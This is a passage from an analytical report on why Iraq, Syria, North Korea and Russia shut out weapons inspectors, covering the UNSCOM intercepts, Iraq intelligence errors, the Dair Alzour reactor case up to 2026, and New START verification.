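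After the 1998 air strikes, Iraq kept UNSCOM's inspectors out. Within days, Iraqi officials declared that the strikes had ended UNSCOM's mission and that its inspectors would never return. Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz said on 21 December that Iraq would discuss monitoring only once sanctions were lifted. The dispute had begun before the bombing. Iraq had banned inspections in August and monitoring in October, then reversed its ban in November under threat of attack. Once the attack had happened, it no longer worked as a threat, and Iraq did not reverse itself again until it faced invasion.

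In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which Iraq also refused to admit. From January 2000 the IAEA made brief yearly visits to check declared uranium at Tuwaitha, as Iraq's safeguards agreement required, but it could not use them to look for anything hidden. This limited access is a precedent for Iran's willingness to open Bushehr while keeping inspectors away from its enriched uranium.

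### Were the inspectors spying?

Three weeks after Desert Fox, American newspapers reported that Iraq's complaint about spying was partly true. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999), in the *Washington Post*, reported that the United States had listened on and off for nearly three years to the coded radio traffic of Saddam's innermost security forces, using equipment that inspectors had secretly installed. In 1996 and 1997, inspectors had carried commercial receivers around Iraq, and the recordings went by hand to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding.

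UNSCOM had a legitimate reason to want the intercepts. Iraq seemed to know in advance where inspectors were going, and UNSCOM wanted to find out how. But the organisations that hid weapons documents also protected Saddam, so the same recordings could help someone find the documents or kill him. The Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed intercept equipment at UNSCOM's request. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the administration gave Butler and his American deputy the parts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, reported that officials described the intelligence as a by-product of the inspectors' work.

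In March 1999 the *Post* described a second operation that is harder to defend. American technicians had hidden antennas in UNSCOM's equipment to pick up microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units. UNSCOM did not know, and the information was unrelated to its mandate, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. A White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had not been told, CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reported.

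The January newspaper reports, which relied on sources in UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan's office, said that this had helped the bombers. The target list fits that claim, since many of the targets were security forces whose radios the Americans had been listening to, but Washington had other ways of finding a palace or a barracks.

Iraq was already hiding equipment from inspectors in 1991, so the spying does not explain why it first obstructed them. The eavesdropping began in February 1996, according to a press report carried by the Global Policy Forum. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, alleged that the CIA had worked closely with UNSCOM, but only since 1992. The revelations did give Iraq a respectable reason to keep inspectors out, at a time when Russia, France and China already wanted a milder inspectorate. Butler announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term. UNMOVIC's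 inspectors were UN employees, whereas many of UNSCOM's had been on loan from governments. UNMOVIC also gave governments no official feedback in exchange for their tips.

It still needed the tips, as the IAEA does, and the governments most willing to supply them may be the ones drawing up target lists. Iraq's experience makes it easier to understand why Iran demands a guarantee that the United States will not use inspectors' findings to plan strikes.

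### Four years of guessing

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, wrote in April 2000 that its "limited picture" of Iraq's chemical and biological work had become even more limited since UNSCOM left. American agencies also lacked information, and a senior policymaker told the WMD Commission that they were "running on fumes". The United States had no embassy in Baghdad. After 1998 the CIA had no dedicated sources of its own reporting on Iraq's weapons programmes, and by 2001 it had only a handful of Iraqi agents of any kind. The National Security Agency could not access the most important communications, and until 2000 satellites photographed Iraq mainly to support the air patrols over its no-fly zones.

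For some time the estimates reflected this ignorance fairly well. In 1999 the American intelligence agencies' joint nuclear committee noted that Iraq had more opportunity for secret work, but found no specific evidence of any. At the end of 2000 the agencies still saw no major steps towards reviving the nuclear programme, and through 2001 they had no evidence of large-scale chemical production.

The October 2002 estimate was far more alarming. Analysts wrote it in about three weeks at the Senate's request. It concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had restarted chemical weapons production and had biological weapons. Most of this rested on a few pieces of new evidence, which analysts interpreted in light of what they already believed.

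The nuclear judgement depended heavily on aluminium tubes that Iraq had been trying to buy since 2001. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, but the Energy Department, which employed the government's nuclear experts, thought they were for artillery rockets. The Energy Department was right, and the old inspection records supported its view. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. But army specialists, who had not checked the tolerances that the Iraqi rocket required, told the CIA that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. When Iraq said they were for rockets, the CIA took this for a cover story.

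For chemical weapons, analysts raised their estimate of Iraq's stock from between 10 and 100 tonnes to between 100 and 500, "much of it added in the last year". They reasoned in steps:

- Satellite images showed a distinctive kind of tanker truck at ammunition depots.
- Iraq had used such trucks to move chemical weapons in the 1980s, so it was probably moving them again.
- There were so many movements that the army must already have the weapons.
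- Iraq must therefore have made more of them recently.

Every step depended on the trucks, which might have been carrying water or standing by to put out fires. Traffic may not have increased either. Analysts began to see more trucks in March 2002, when the United States expanded its satellite coverage of suspect sites, and many of them did not know that the coverage had changed. Suppose such a truck is at a depot one day in ten. A satellite that photographs the depot ten times a year will catch it about once, and one that photographs it fifty times will catch it about five times, even though the truck is there no more often. Satellites had rarely photographed Al Musayyib barracks before, so the analysts had no baseline for it, though it was one of the sites that worried them most.

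Almost everything the agencies believed about mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented his account. Some CIA officers had doubts about him before the war, but nobody told Colin Powell, the secretary of state, about them before he presented the American case to the Security Council.

### What the searches found

Inspectors returned in late November 2002, under a new Security Council resolution and the threat of invasion. In just under four months, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of them new to inspectors. It found more than 70 missiles that exceeded the permitted range and a few old, empty chemical munitions. British intelligence supplied leads on 19 sites. Inspectors fully searched seven of them and found relevant material at two: missile engines at one and nuclear documents from 1991 at the other. The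 IAEA concluded that the aluminium tubes were probably for rockets, and it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme by the time inspectors left on 17 March 2003.

UNMOVIC did not clear Iraq. Its head, Hans Blix, told the UN that 10,000 litres of anthrax might still exist. In four months, UNMOVIC could not resolve questions that UNSCOM had failed to resolve in seven years, and Iraq had no records of what it had destroyed.

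After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led search team, could search throughout the country and question Iraqi officials. It concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons programme after 1991 and had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks that year, and it found no credible signs that chemical production had resumed. It found no biological stockpiles or mobile laboratories. The agencies had been right about the missiles and about Saddam's continuing interest in weapons of mass destruction, since the group judged that he meant to resume chemical work once sanctions ended. Probably only six or seven senior officials knew that he had halted the programmes, and he did not tell his generals until late 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons. He had kept up the uncertainty partly to deter Iran.

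### How much did the missing inspectors matter?

A CIA-commissioned review found that the agencies' analysis had relied heavily on information from before late 1998 and on old, untested assumptions. The information was old because the inspectors had left, but their departure does not explain why the agencies became much more confident in 2002, after more than three years without inspectors.

The CIA and other American agencies also reached different conclusions, though none of them had inspectors in Iraq to rely on. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw at most a limited nuclear effort. The Energy Department was right about the tubes but still thought, on other, weaker grounds, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

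There was much less disagreement about chemical and biological weapons, and the absence of inspectors probably matters more there. By 1998 the IAEA had a fairly complete picture of Iraq's old nuclear programme, which gave analysts a decent baseline for judging what might have happened since. UNSCOM still had large unexplained remainders, and no usable balance for biological weapons, so for chemical and biological weapons analysts had a list of things that nobody could account for. That list alone did not show that Iraq still had the weapons. Analysts inferred that they were probably still there, and then that the stocks were growing. The WMD Commission found that analysts had in effect demanded proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. In 12 years the agencies did not produce one paper on whether Saddam might have destroyed them.

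Political pressure is the hardest cause to measure. The Commission found no evidence that it had changed any judgement, and every analyst it asked denied it. This is some evidence against pressure, but analysts who had given way to it might not say so, or even know it. The Commission also described a "climate" in which analysts were too ready to accept dubious information, and a senior intelligence officer told it that colleagues had come to think war inevitable. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the sudden shift in October 2002 "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence from policymakers. In July 2004 a Senate inquiry blamed the agencies for "group failure", but BASIC (2004) pointed out that the committee had put off a full assessment of the White House's role until after that year's presidential election.

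In Britain, a review led by Lord (Robin) Butler, a retired civil servant unconnected with UNSCOM's chairman, found no deliberate distortion, according to RFE/RL. But Disarmament Diplomacy reported that the review criticised the government's public dossier of September 2002 for leaving out the intelligence committee's warnings about how little it knew, calling this "a serious weakness". The Iraq Inquiry (2016) went further and found that the government had presented the threat "with a certainty that was not justified". Politics seems to have affected the public account of the evidence more than the secret one, though nobody has ruled out that it affected both in Washington.

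The inspectors' return in November 2002 came closest to testing whether access would have prevented the mistake. They searched hundreds of sites, with mostly negative results. The Joint Intelligence Committee did not formally reassess its evidence, and the CIA kept insisting that the tubes were for centrifuges. British and American officials took the failure to find weapons as a sign of how well Iraq had hidden them.

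## How did Syria keep inspectors out after 2007?

Syria kept inspectors out by delaying, without ever announcing that it was suspending its safeguards agreement or leaving the NPT. Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Syria's eastern desert in September 2007, and the following June Syria let the IAEA visit the site once. For the next 16 years it put off requests to see three other locations linked to the reactor. Syria had already made fuel for the reactor, but inspectors did not see that fuel until August 2026.

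### Silence on both sides

Israeli aircraft destroyed the building, at a site known as al-Kibar or Dair Alzour, on 6 September 2007. Days later, Syria demolished what was left, bulldozed the ground and put up a new building over the buried rubble, according to the Washington Institute, a think tank. The IAEA later saw in satellite images that Syria had first salvaged much of the equipment and had buried the rest within seven weeks. The images also showed that Syria had covered parts of the ruin, which may have hidden the salvage work.

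Israel did not publicly admit the raid until March 2018. The United States first briefed the IAEA in April 2008, seven months after the bombing, and told Congress and the press that month.

The reasons for the early silence are fairly easy to infer. Syria could not complain that Israel had destroyed a reactor without admitting that it had built one and not declared it, and if it had claimed the building was non-nuclear, people would have asked to see the ruins. Israel probably had less to fear if Syria could pretend little had happened, since a public boast would have made it harder for President Bashar al-Assad to do nothing.

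In its first report on the case, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008), the IAEA complained that the use of force and the late information had "severely hampered" its work. It could find no high-resolution commercial image of the site taken between the bombing and 24 October 2007, by which time Syria had largely cleared it. For those crucial weeks, the agency had to rely on pictures from member states, and it needed their permission to show them to Syria.

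If someone had told the IAEA about the site in September 2007, it could have tried to order its own photographs of the demolition. Inspectors might still not have seen the rubble, since Syria would have had to let them in. Telling the agency before the raid would have made a bigger difference, because inspectors could then have asked to see a standing building. But Syria might have used the warning to hide things or to stall while it finished the reactor, as its response suggests when the IAEA asked to see the three other locations in May 2008.

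### One visit and many reasons

On 2 May 2008, the IAEA asked to visit Dair Alzour and the three locations. Shortly afterwards, satellite images showed landscaping at all three and the removal of large containers. On 31 May, Syria agreed to let the IAEA visit only Dair Alzour.

Inspectors spent 23 June at the site. Syria opened every building there but produced no documents to support its claim that the destroyed one had been an ordinary military installation. The inspectors took environmental samples, and laboratories found particles of natural (unenriched) uranium in them. The particles were "anthropogenic", meaning they came from chemical processing and not from the local soil.

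Syria replied that the uranium must have come from the Israeli missiles. It pointed out that one sample had contained just three particles, while four others taken within 30 metres had contained none. The IAEA thought this explanation improbable, given the particles' shape and distribution. Debris from the building or information about the missiles might have settled the question, but Syria would not give access to the debris, and Israel, which did not yet admit to the raid, had supplied no additional information by May 2011.

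Syria's reasons for refusing further access changed over the years. The table draws on the agency's reports from 2008, September 2010, November 2010 and August 2024. The source for the demand to close the file is Heinrich (2008), a Reuters story that quoted Syria's nuclear energy chief, Ibrahim Othman.

| Date | Syria's reason |
|---|---|
| July 2008 | It had yet to make "the necessary arrangements" with other Syrian bodies |
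| August 2008 | Any next step had to wait for the laboratory results |
| November 2008 | The results showed too little uranium to matter, so the agency should close the file |
| By September 2010 | The sites were military and non-nuclear, so Syria owed no more information |
| By September 2010 | It had disposed of the debris, so no one could examine it |
| February 2012 | The security situation was difficult, and a detailed answer would come later |

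Several of these reasons were plausible when Syria gave them. A host may well want to see laboratory results before it agrees to another visit, and by 2012 Syria was descending into civil war. The claim about military sites was the weakest. The IAEA answered that comprehensive safeguards agreements contain no exception for military sites, and it repeatedly offered to arrange visits that would protect military secrets. By November 2010 it was warning that some of the information about Dair Alzour had deteriorated or "been lost entirely".

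Meanwhile, Syria kept dealing with the IAEA over its small declared research reactor near Damascus. Inspectors found unexplained uranium particles there too, in 2008 and 2009. Syria offered two explanations that did not fit the samples, then admitted to unreported experiments with tens of grams of a uranium compound. It eventually let inspectors into the plant at Homs that had supplied the raw material, and in May 2011 the IAEA returned the matter to routine checking. Syria, like Iraq at Tuwaitha and Iran later at Bushehr, could point to real inspections at a site where it had little to lose.

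### A finding without access

The IAEA concluded in a May 2011 report that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor. No inspector had been to Dair Alzour for almost three years, so the agency relied mainly on evidence that Syria had been unable to hide.

The building, including its large underground part, was similar in size to North Korea's plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon. Pictures taken just after the bombing showed what appeared to be a central hall, a cylindrical radiation shield and a pool for spent fuel.

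Syria said that pumps on the river supplied a civilian water treatment plant about 5 km away, but no pipe connected the two before the raid. The pumps fed the destroyed building, and another pipe ran from the building back to the river downstream of the pumps, as one would expect if the water was cooling a reactor. After the raid, Syria removed sections of the return pipe and laid a new pipe to the treatment plant, which made the layout consistent with its account.

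Syria's atomic energy body also bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation, between 2002 and 2006. Syria said the barite was for radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. After the bombing, Syria stopped the remaining deliveries. None of this is proof, and it is weaker evidence than the pipes, because a hospital can use barite and an official can fill in a form wrongly.

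On 9 June 2011 the board found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council. The vote was 17 to six, with 11 abstentions, according to Crail's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*. Diplomats from abstaining countries said that the agency's wording, "very likely", was not definite enough, and they disliked its reliance on other governments' intelligence. Hibbs's *The IAEA and Syria* (2011) reported that the agency's experts were virtually certain and that cautious lawyers had added the qualification. Although Syria's demolition had not fooled the agency, it gave doubtful governments a respectable reason to abstain.

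The bombing gave the countries that voted against or abstained another argument. Russia, which voted against, argued that the site "no longer exists and therefore poses no threat to international peace and security". A diplomat from an abstaining country told Crail that if there had ever been a threat, the Israelis had destroyed it. This argument is reasonable for the reactor itself, but it overlooks the fuel the reactor would have needed, which nobody had found.

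Russia and China could veto any action by the Council, and it took none. Better evidence might not have changed that. Hibbs linked Russia's vote to its comfortable relationship with Damascus and its anger over NATO's intervention in Libya. European governments also tried to get the Council to condemn Assad's violent suppression of protests, but withdrew their draft when Russia and China threatened to veto it.

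The agency also never called for a "special inspection" in Syria, which its safeguards agreements allow when ordinary access is not enough. It had called for only two before, in Romania in 1992 and in North Korea in 1993, and North Korea refused. Washington urged the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, to request one. Bruno Pellaud, a former head of safeguards at the agency, thought a Syrian refusal would have given the referral "much more substance". That seems right, because the board would then have been judging a plain refusal, which could be proved without intelligence photographs.

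Indonesia's Antara news agency reported that Syria's envoy called the vote "regrettable" but suggested his government would not retaliate. Iran removed 27 cameras after a critical vote in 2022. Syria had less reason to retaliate in this way because it was already withholding everything inspectors most wanted to see.

### The sites reopen

The case then made little progress for more than a decade. In August 2023 Grossi, by then the agency's director general, wrote to Syria offering to talk, and in March 2024 he met Assad in Damascus. That June, with Assad still in power, inspectors visited two of the three linked locations and took samples. Syria promised access to the third by November.

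Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Six months later the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, agreed to give the agency unrestricted access to four locations, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Gains Access to Former Syrian Nuclear Sites*. In September 2025 the agency reported that samples from one of the three linked locations contained a significant number of processed natural uranium particles. The new authorities said they had no information that might explain the particles, according to Ynet's *UN finds uranium traces at Syria nuclear site destroyed by Israel*.

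In a letter of 17 July 2026, Syria told the IAEA about a store of nuclear material outside Damascus. Inspectors who went there in August confirmed about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). Of this, 55 tonnes were fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste. At Dair Alzour, excavation uncovered a cooling system consistent with a reactor's. Grossi said that the reactor had been "almost completed" and that the old government had very possibly set off explosions of its own there to hinder an investigation (Zappei and Colborne, 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*).

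The agency also now found that one of the three linked locations had been for making fuel or preparing uranium for it, another had held construction materials, and Syria had planned to use the third for reprocessing, according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). In November 2008, a senior UN official had said that the agency had no information suggesting that any of them was involved in fuel production or reprocessing, the Arms Control Association reported at the time. The agency had so little information because Syria would not let it inspect the locations.

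On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board unanimously closed the Syrian case, in the same week that it reported Iran to the Security Council. According to QNA's *IAEA Board Ends Syria's "Non-Compliance" Case*, Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia had proposed the resolution, which also encourages Syria to let work at Dair Alzour continue. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States said in their statement on Iran that Iran too could "choose a different path".

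The board closed the case with some questions still open. Zappei (2026) reports in *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* that the agency was awaiting results from samples taken at two further locations in August. In *Syria*, Britain's representative, Farrey (2026), supported the resolution but still wanted to know where the material had come from. The IAEA had said in 2011 that its information pointed to North Korean help with the reactor, but Grossi said he had no current request to investigate that connection further. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American group that studies proliferation, complained that the full scope of the reprocessing plans was still unknown.

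### What obstruction gained, and what ended it

By obstructing inspectors, Syria kept the uranium out of the IAEA's accounts for almost 19 years after the bombing, and Assad avoided having to explain who had helped him. Obstruction did not get Syria its reactor back. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that the research and storage sites that survived the raid were mostly inactive. Anyone who inferred guilt from Syria's refusals would have been right, although the same reasoning led to the wrong conclusion about Iraq in 2002.

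In *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), Iran's delegation to the IAEA blamed Israeli attacks and threats for the long delay, and said that a deputy head of the agency had acknowledged on 2 September that past attacks had impeded access in Syria. The agency criticised the bombing in reports in 2008 and 2011, which partly supports Iran's account. But the bombing does not explain why Syria kept inspectors away from three places that Israel had not hit.

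The change of government probably explains why Syria stopped obstructing inspectors over the fuel, since Sharaa's government could admit everything and blame its predecessor. But the first new access came under Assad, nine months before he fell, counting from his meeting with Grossi. Control of territory also mattered. The EU said in June 2026 that inspectors had still not been to Dair Alzour, and it hoped that a January agreement between Damascus and the Syrian Democratic Forces, a Kurdish-led militia, would make a visit possible.

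Outside pressure may also have played a part. Axios reported that the August inspections followed American diplomacy that had produced understandings with both Syria and Israel. Two Israeli officials said that Assad's government had kept material for the reactor at a place called "Site 99", which Israel and the United States had been watching closely for two years. If this was the store that Syria declared in July, its new rulers disclosed something that both governments already suspected. But those governments did not know everything about it. According to *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026), American officials were describing the material as uranium oxide a week before Grossi's visit, when much of it was finished reactor fuel.

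In the nine months between Assad's meeting with Grossi and his overthrow, his government let inspectors into places it had had 16 years to clean, but did not tell them about the stored fuel. Assad might eventually have declared it himself.

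## Why did North Korea and Russia leave verification?

North Korea and Russia both shut out inspectors although the other party to their agreement had not bombed them. North Korea expelled the IAEA at the end of 2002, after the United States and its partners cut off its fuel oil. Russia turned American inspectors away in August 2022, about four months before drones first hit its bomber bases, and only later gave the drones as a reason. Countries can therefore shut out inspectors without being attacked, which makes it harder to say how much the bombing explains why Iran, Iraq and Syria did so.

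### North Korea's undeclared plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. The country then declared that it had separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel once, in 1990, at its Yongbyon nuclear complex. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste from the process. The isotopes in plutonium depend on how long the fuel was in the reactor, and waste from the same fuel should have a matching composition. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium did not match the waste or the fuel's declared history. North Korea had probably separated plutonium on other occasions, and the agency could not say whether the undeclared amount was "grams or kilograms".

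More waste samples might have settled the question. The agency asked to see two sites at Yongbyon that it believed were connected with nuclear waste. Inspectors had briefly visited one of them, a one-storey building under military control, in September 1992 and learned only afterwards that it had a basement. North Korea would not let them back. It said the sites were military, as Syria later said of its own, and objected to the agency's use of information from a third party.

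In February 1993 the agency formally requested a special inspection. On 10 March North Korea put off its answer, citing a joint American and South Korean military exercise and its own "state of semi war". Two days later it announced that it was leaving the NPT. The inspectors' discovery explains the dispute better than any threat does, because North Korea had been refusing access to the two sites since before the exercise began, though the exercise may have alarmed it. WISE International reported that North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, after talks with the United States and one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

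### Fuel oil for inspections

For the next year North Korea let inspectors maintain their seals and cameras but do little else. In May 1994 it hurriedly unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that prevented the IAEA from working out the reactor's history, according to the agency's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. In June North Korea left the agency. Jimmy Carter, the former American president, flew to Pyongyang that month, and his visit led to a deal in October called the Agreed Framework.

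Under the deal, North Korea froze its reactor, its reprocessing plant and related facilities. In return, the United States would arrange for North Korea to receive two modern power reactors, and heavy fuel oil until the reactors were ready. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon continuously for the next eight years to check the freeze, but 17 rounds of technical talks made no progress on the original discrepancy.

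The IAEA and North Korea never agreed on why inspectors were at Yongbyon. The IAEA regarded their work as part of what North Korea owed under its safeguards agreement, whether or not it received oil, while North Korea regarded it as part of a trade with Washington that included the oil. In October 2002 the United States said North Korean officials had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, and the consortium supplying the oil suspended deliveries from December. On 12 December North Korea told the IAEA that it was ending its nuclear freeze because the oil had stopped.

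The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2002) records what followed almost day by day. North Korea asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras, and the agency proposed a meeting of experts to decide which had to stay. On 21 December inspectors reported that North Korea had cut most of the seals at the reactor. The next day it cut the seals and disabled the cameras at the pond holding more than 8,000 spent fuel rods. By 24 December it had done the same at the reprocessing plant, which could extract plutonium from the rods. On 27 December it wrote that the inspectors' mission had "automatically come to its end" with the freeze. The last two inspectors were due to leave on 31 December, 19 days after the first letter.

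North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003. In its statement, reproduced in KCNA's *Text of North Korea’s Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003), the government complained that President George W. Bush had placed it in an "axis of evil" and made it a target for pre-emptive nuclear attack. It called the IAEA "a servant and a spokesman for the US". It also blamed the end of the oil shipments and two critical resolutions by the agency's board, the second adopted four days earlier.

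North Korea had some reason to fear an attack. Bush had named three countries in that speech, and his government was preparing to invade one of them, Iraq. But North Korea let the inspectors stay at Yongbyon for almost eleven months after the speech in January 2002, and expelled them within weeks of losing its oil. The accusation about enrichment also came that autumn and would have led to demands to inspect an undeclared programme, so the loss of oil may not have been the whole reason either.

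North Korea also left room for a deal. It said it had no intention of making nuclear weapons and might prove this through separate verification with the United States, without the IAEA. RFE/RL reported that North Korea wanted a non-aggression pact, and that similar threats in 1993 and 1994 had won it energy concessions. It was probably bargaining, since it offered separate verification while expelling the IAEA's inspectors, but it could also have been stalling while it extracted the plutonium.

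### One day's notice

The NPT requires a state to give three months' notice before it leaves. North Korea said its withdrawal took effect at once because it had suspended its 1993 notice with only one day left. This argument depends on treating the suspension as a pause. If the suspension instead cancelled the notice, North Korea had to give a new three months' notice.

Kirgis (2003), an American law professor, thought in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* that North Korea had broken the notice rule but that its withdrawal might still be valid. In Kirgis's reading, the treaty words the notice as a promise, not a condition for leaving. A country that could show harm from the short notice might, in theory, claim compensation. The IAEA said it was not a party to the NPT and could not decide who belonged to it, and the treaty's members never issued an agreed ruling.

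The dispute made little practical difference to inspections. The inspectors had left ten days before the announcement, when North Korea was still obliged to admit them under any interpretation. Even if the full three-month notice period applied, it ended that April.

### What happened while nobody was watching

The IAEA said only that the spent fuel rods at Yongbyon contained "a significant amount of plutonium". Once the cameras were off, the agency could not tell how many rods North Korea had reprocessed, or when. It also lost track of the small stock of separated plutonium at the reprocessing plant. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, less than four years after it expelled the inspectors.

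Inspectors returned in July 2007 under a new deal, confirmed that five facilities at Yongbyon had shut down and applied new seals. In September 2008 North Korea had them remove the seals from the reprocessing plant. In April 2009, again without having been attacked, North Korea ended all cooperation days after the UN Security Council condemned one of its rocket launches, and the inspectors left on the 16th. It tested a second bomb the following month.

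No inspector has been back. The agency now relies largely on satellite images, from which it can still make fairly detailed guesses. In 2021 it saw signs of work at the reprocessing plant from mid-February to early July. Global Issues' *IAEA ‘deeply troubled’ by DPRK nuclear reactor development* (2021) reported that the agency judged five months long enough to process a full batch of spent fuel, whereas treating waste or doing maintenance would have taken less time. The agency could estimate how long the plant was active, but this did not measure how much plutonium it produced.

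Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer who helped negotiate the 1992 agreement, told NK News that North Korea probably had "residual angst" about inspectors catching it under-reporting. She thought North Korea was unlikely to invite them back except as part of a package deal.

### How New START worked

New START was a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, which both already had thousands of nuclear weapons and did not have to hide that fact. It limited each country to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and a total of 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not. The two countries inspected each other directly, without an international agency.

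*The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), in the American Journal of International Law, describes the treaty's verification system. The two governments exchanged databases of their weapons and bases twice a year. Between exchanges, they notified each other when a missile or bomber moved or changed status, and each of these weapons had its own identifier. Each government could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year to check the records. They also exchanged telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. A joint commission met to settle disputes. By February 2023, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications.

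Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers fairly well, but they cannot count the warheads under a missile's nose cone. Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads on 540 deployed missiles and bombers, one warhead below the limit. If Russia had then added one warhead to each of 54 missiles, it would have been 53 over the limit, but a satellite would still have counted 540 missiles and bombers. To detect the change, the United States would have needed inspectors at the bases or some other source inside Russia's forces.

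### Russia refuses, then suspends

The United States and Russia agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. In the summer of 2022 the United States wanted to restart them and gave notice of a visit. On 8 August Russia exempted all its sites from inspection, under a clause of the treaty that allowed temporary exemptions in exceptional cases.

Russia complained in its *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022) that sanctions had closed Western airspace to its inspectors' planes and made transit visas harder to get, while American inspectors had no such trouble. It added that COVID-19 was still spreading in the United States. Russia promised to allow inspections again as soon as these problems were solved. The statement did not mention an attack, and DW noted at the time that Russia had not given the war in Ukraine as its reason.

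The travel problem may have been real, but the United States said it was ready to receive Russian inspectors and that nothing prevented them from coming. It also argued that the exemption clause was for specific difficulties at specific sites, and that Russia had named none. In November Russia called off a meeting of the joint commission four days before it was due to begin. The two sides could have discussed flights and visas there, so the cancellation makes it harder to believe that these were the main obstacle.

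Drones hit Engels and Dyagilevo, two bases for Russia's long-range bombers, on 5 December 2022, and Russia blamed Ukraine. In January 2023 the US State Department formally found Russia in breach of the treaty. Russia then added the attacks to its reasons for leaving verification. Its *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023), published on 8 February, said that Ukraine had used American technical and intelligence help to try to strike sites open to inspection.

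On 21 February Vladimir Putin told parliament that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty but not withdrawing. He said that NATO specialists had equipped and updated the drones Ukraine used against the bomber bases, and that to ask for inspections there now "simply sounds insane" (Kremlin, 2023). The Russian Foreign Ministry went further the same day and accused the United States of using the attacks to "probe the protection" of sites listed under the treaty. Neither Putin nor the ministry offered evidence that the United States had helped with these strikes.

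Even if Russia was right about the help, the attacks cannot explain why it had already refused inspections in August and cancelled the November meeting. They may have contributed to the harsher step in February, but by then Russia had many other grievances, including American missile defences, the British and French arsenals, and more than 100 American launchers and bombers that it said Washington had improperly stopped counting. Its terms for coming back also had little to do with its air bases. It wanted a general change in American policy, and *Russia Suspends New START* (Bugos, 2023) reported that this meant cutting off support for Ukraine. Iran has asked for a guarantee that nobody will use inspectors' findings to plan air strikes. Russia did not ask for one in its February statements, though that would have been the obvious request if its main concern had been the safety of its bombers.

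*Russia Suspends the New START Treaty* (2023), from the Polish research institute PISM, interprets the suspension as an attempt to frighten the West into concessions over Ukraine. This explanation fits Russia's terms better than the drone attacks do. In any case, withholding data did not protect the aircraft. In June 2025, more than two years after the suspension, Ukrainian drones destroyed or damaged bombers parked in the open at several bases, where satellites could photograph them.

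### The American reply

The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded in stages. The table draws on the US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023).

| Exchange | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Refused from August 2022 | Revoked Russian inspectors' visas from June 2023 |
| Twice-yearly database | Withheld from March 2023 | Withheld from March 2023 |
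| Notices of movements and changes in status | Stopped in February 2023 | Stopped in June 2023 |
| Test-flight data | Would not meet to agree on which launches to cover | Declined to supply it alone |
| Notices of missile launches, under a 1988 agreement | Promised to continue | Continued |
| Limits on weapons | Promised to keep to them | Kept to them |

The United States waited ten months before it closed its own bases to Russian inspectors. Russia had not asked to send any since February 2020, so it lost little when the United States revoked their visas. Losing the database and the daily notices probably hurt Russia more. But in May 2023 the United States still published its totals of 662 deployed missiles and bombers, with 1,419 warheads. Russia got these totals without publishing its own, although they were a small part of the data the United States was withholding.

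The State Department concluded that the lack of inspections threatened its ability to verify Russia's compliance with the warhead limit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*. Deep Cuts, a project of American, German and Russian arms control experts, expected each side to gradually lose confidence in the other's warhead numbers. An old count becomes less useful each month rather than all at once, because loading hundreds of warheads onto missiles takes time. By early 2026, Russia's last declaration was more than three years old.

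### After the treaty

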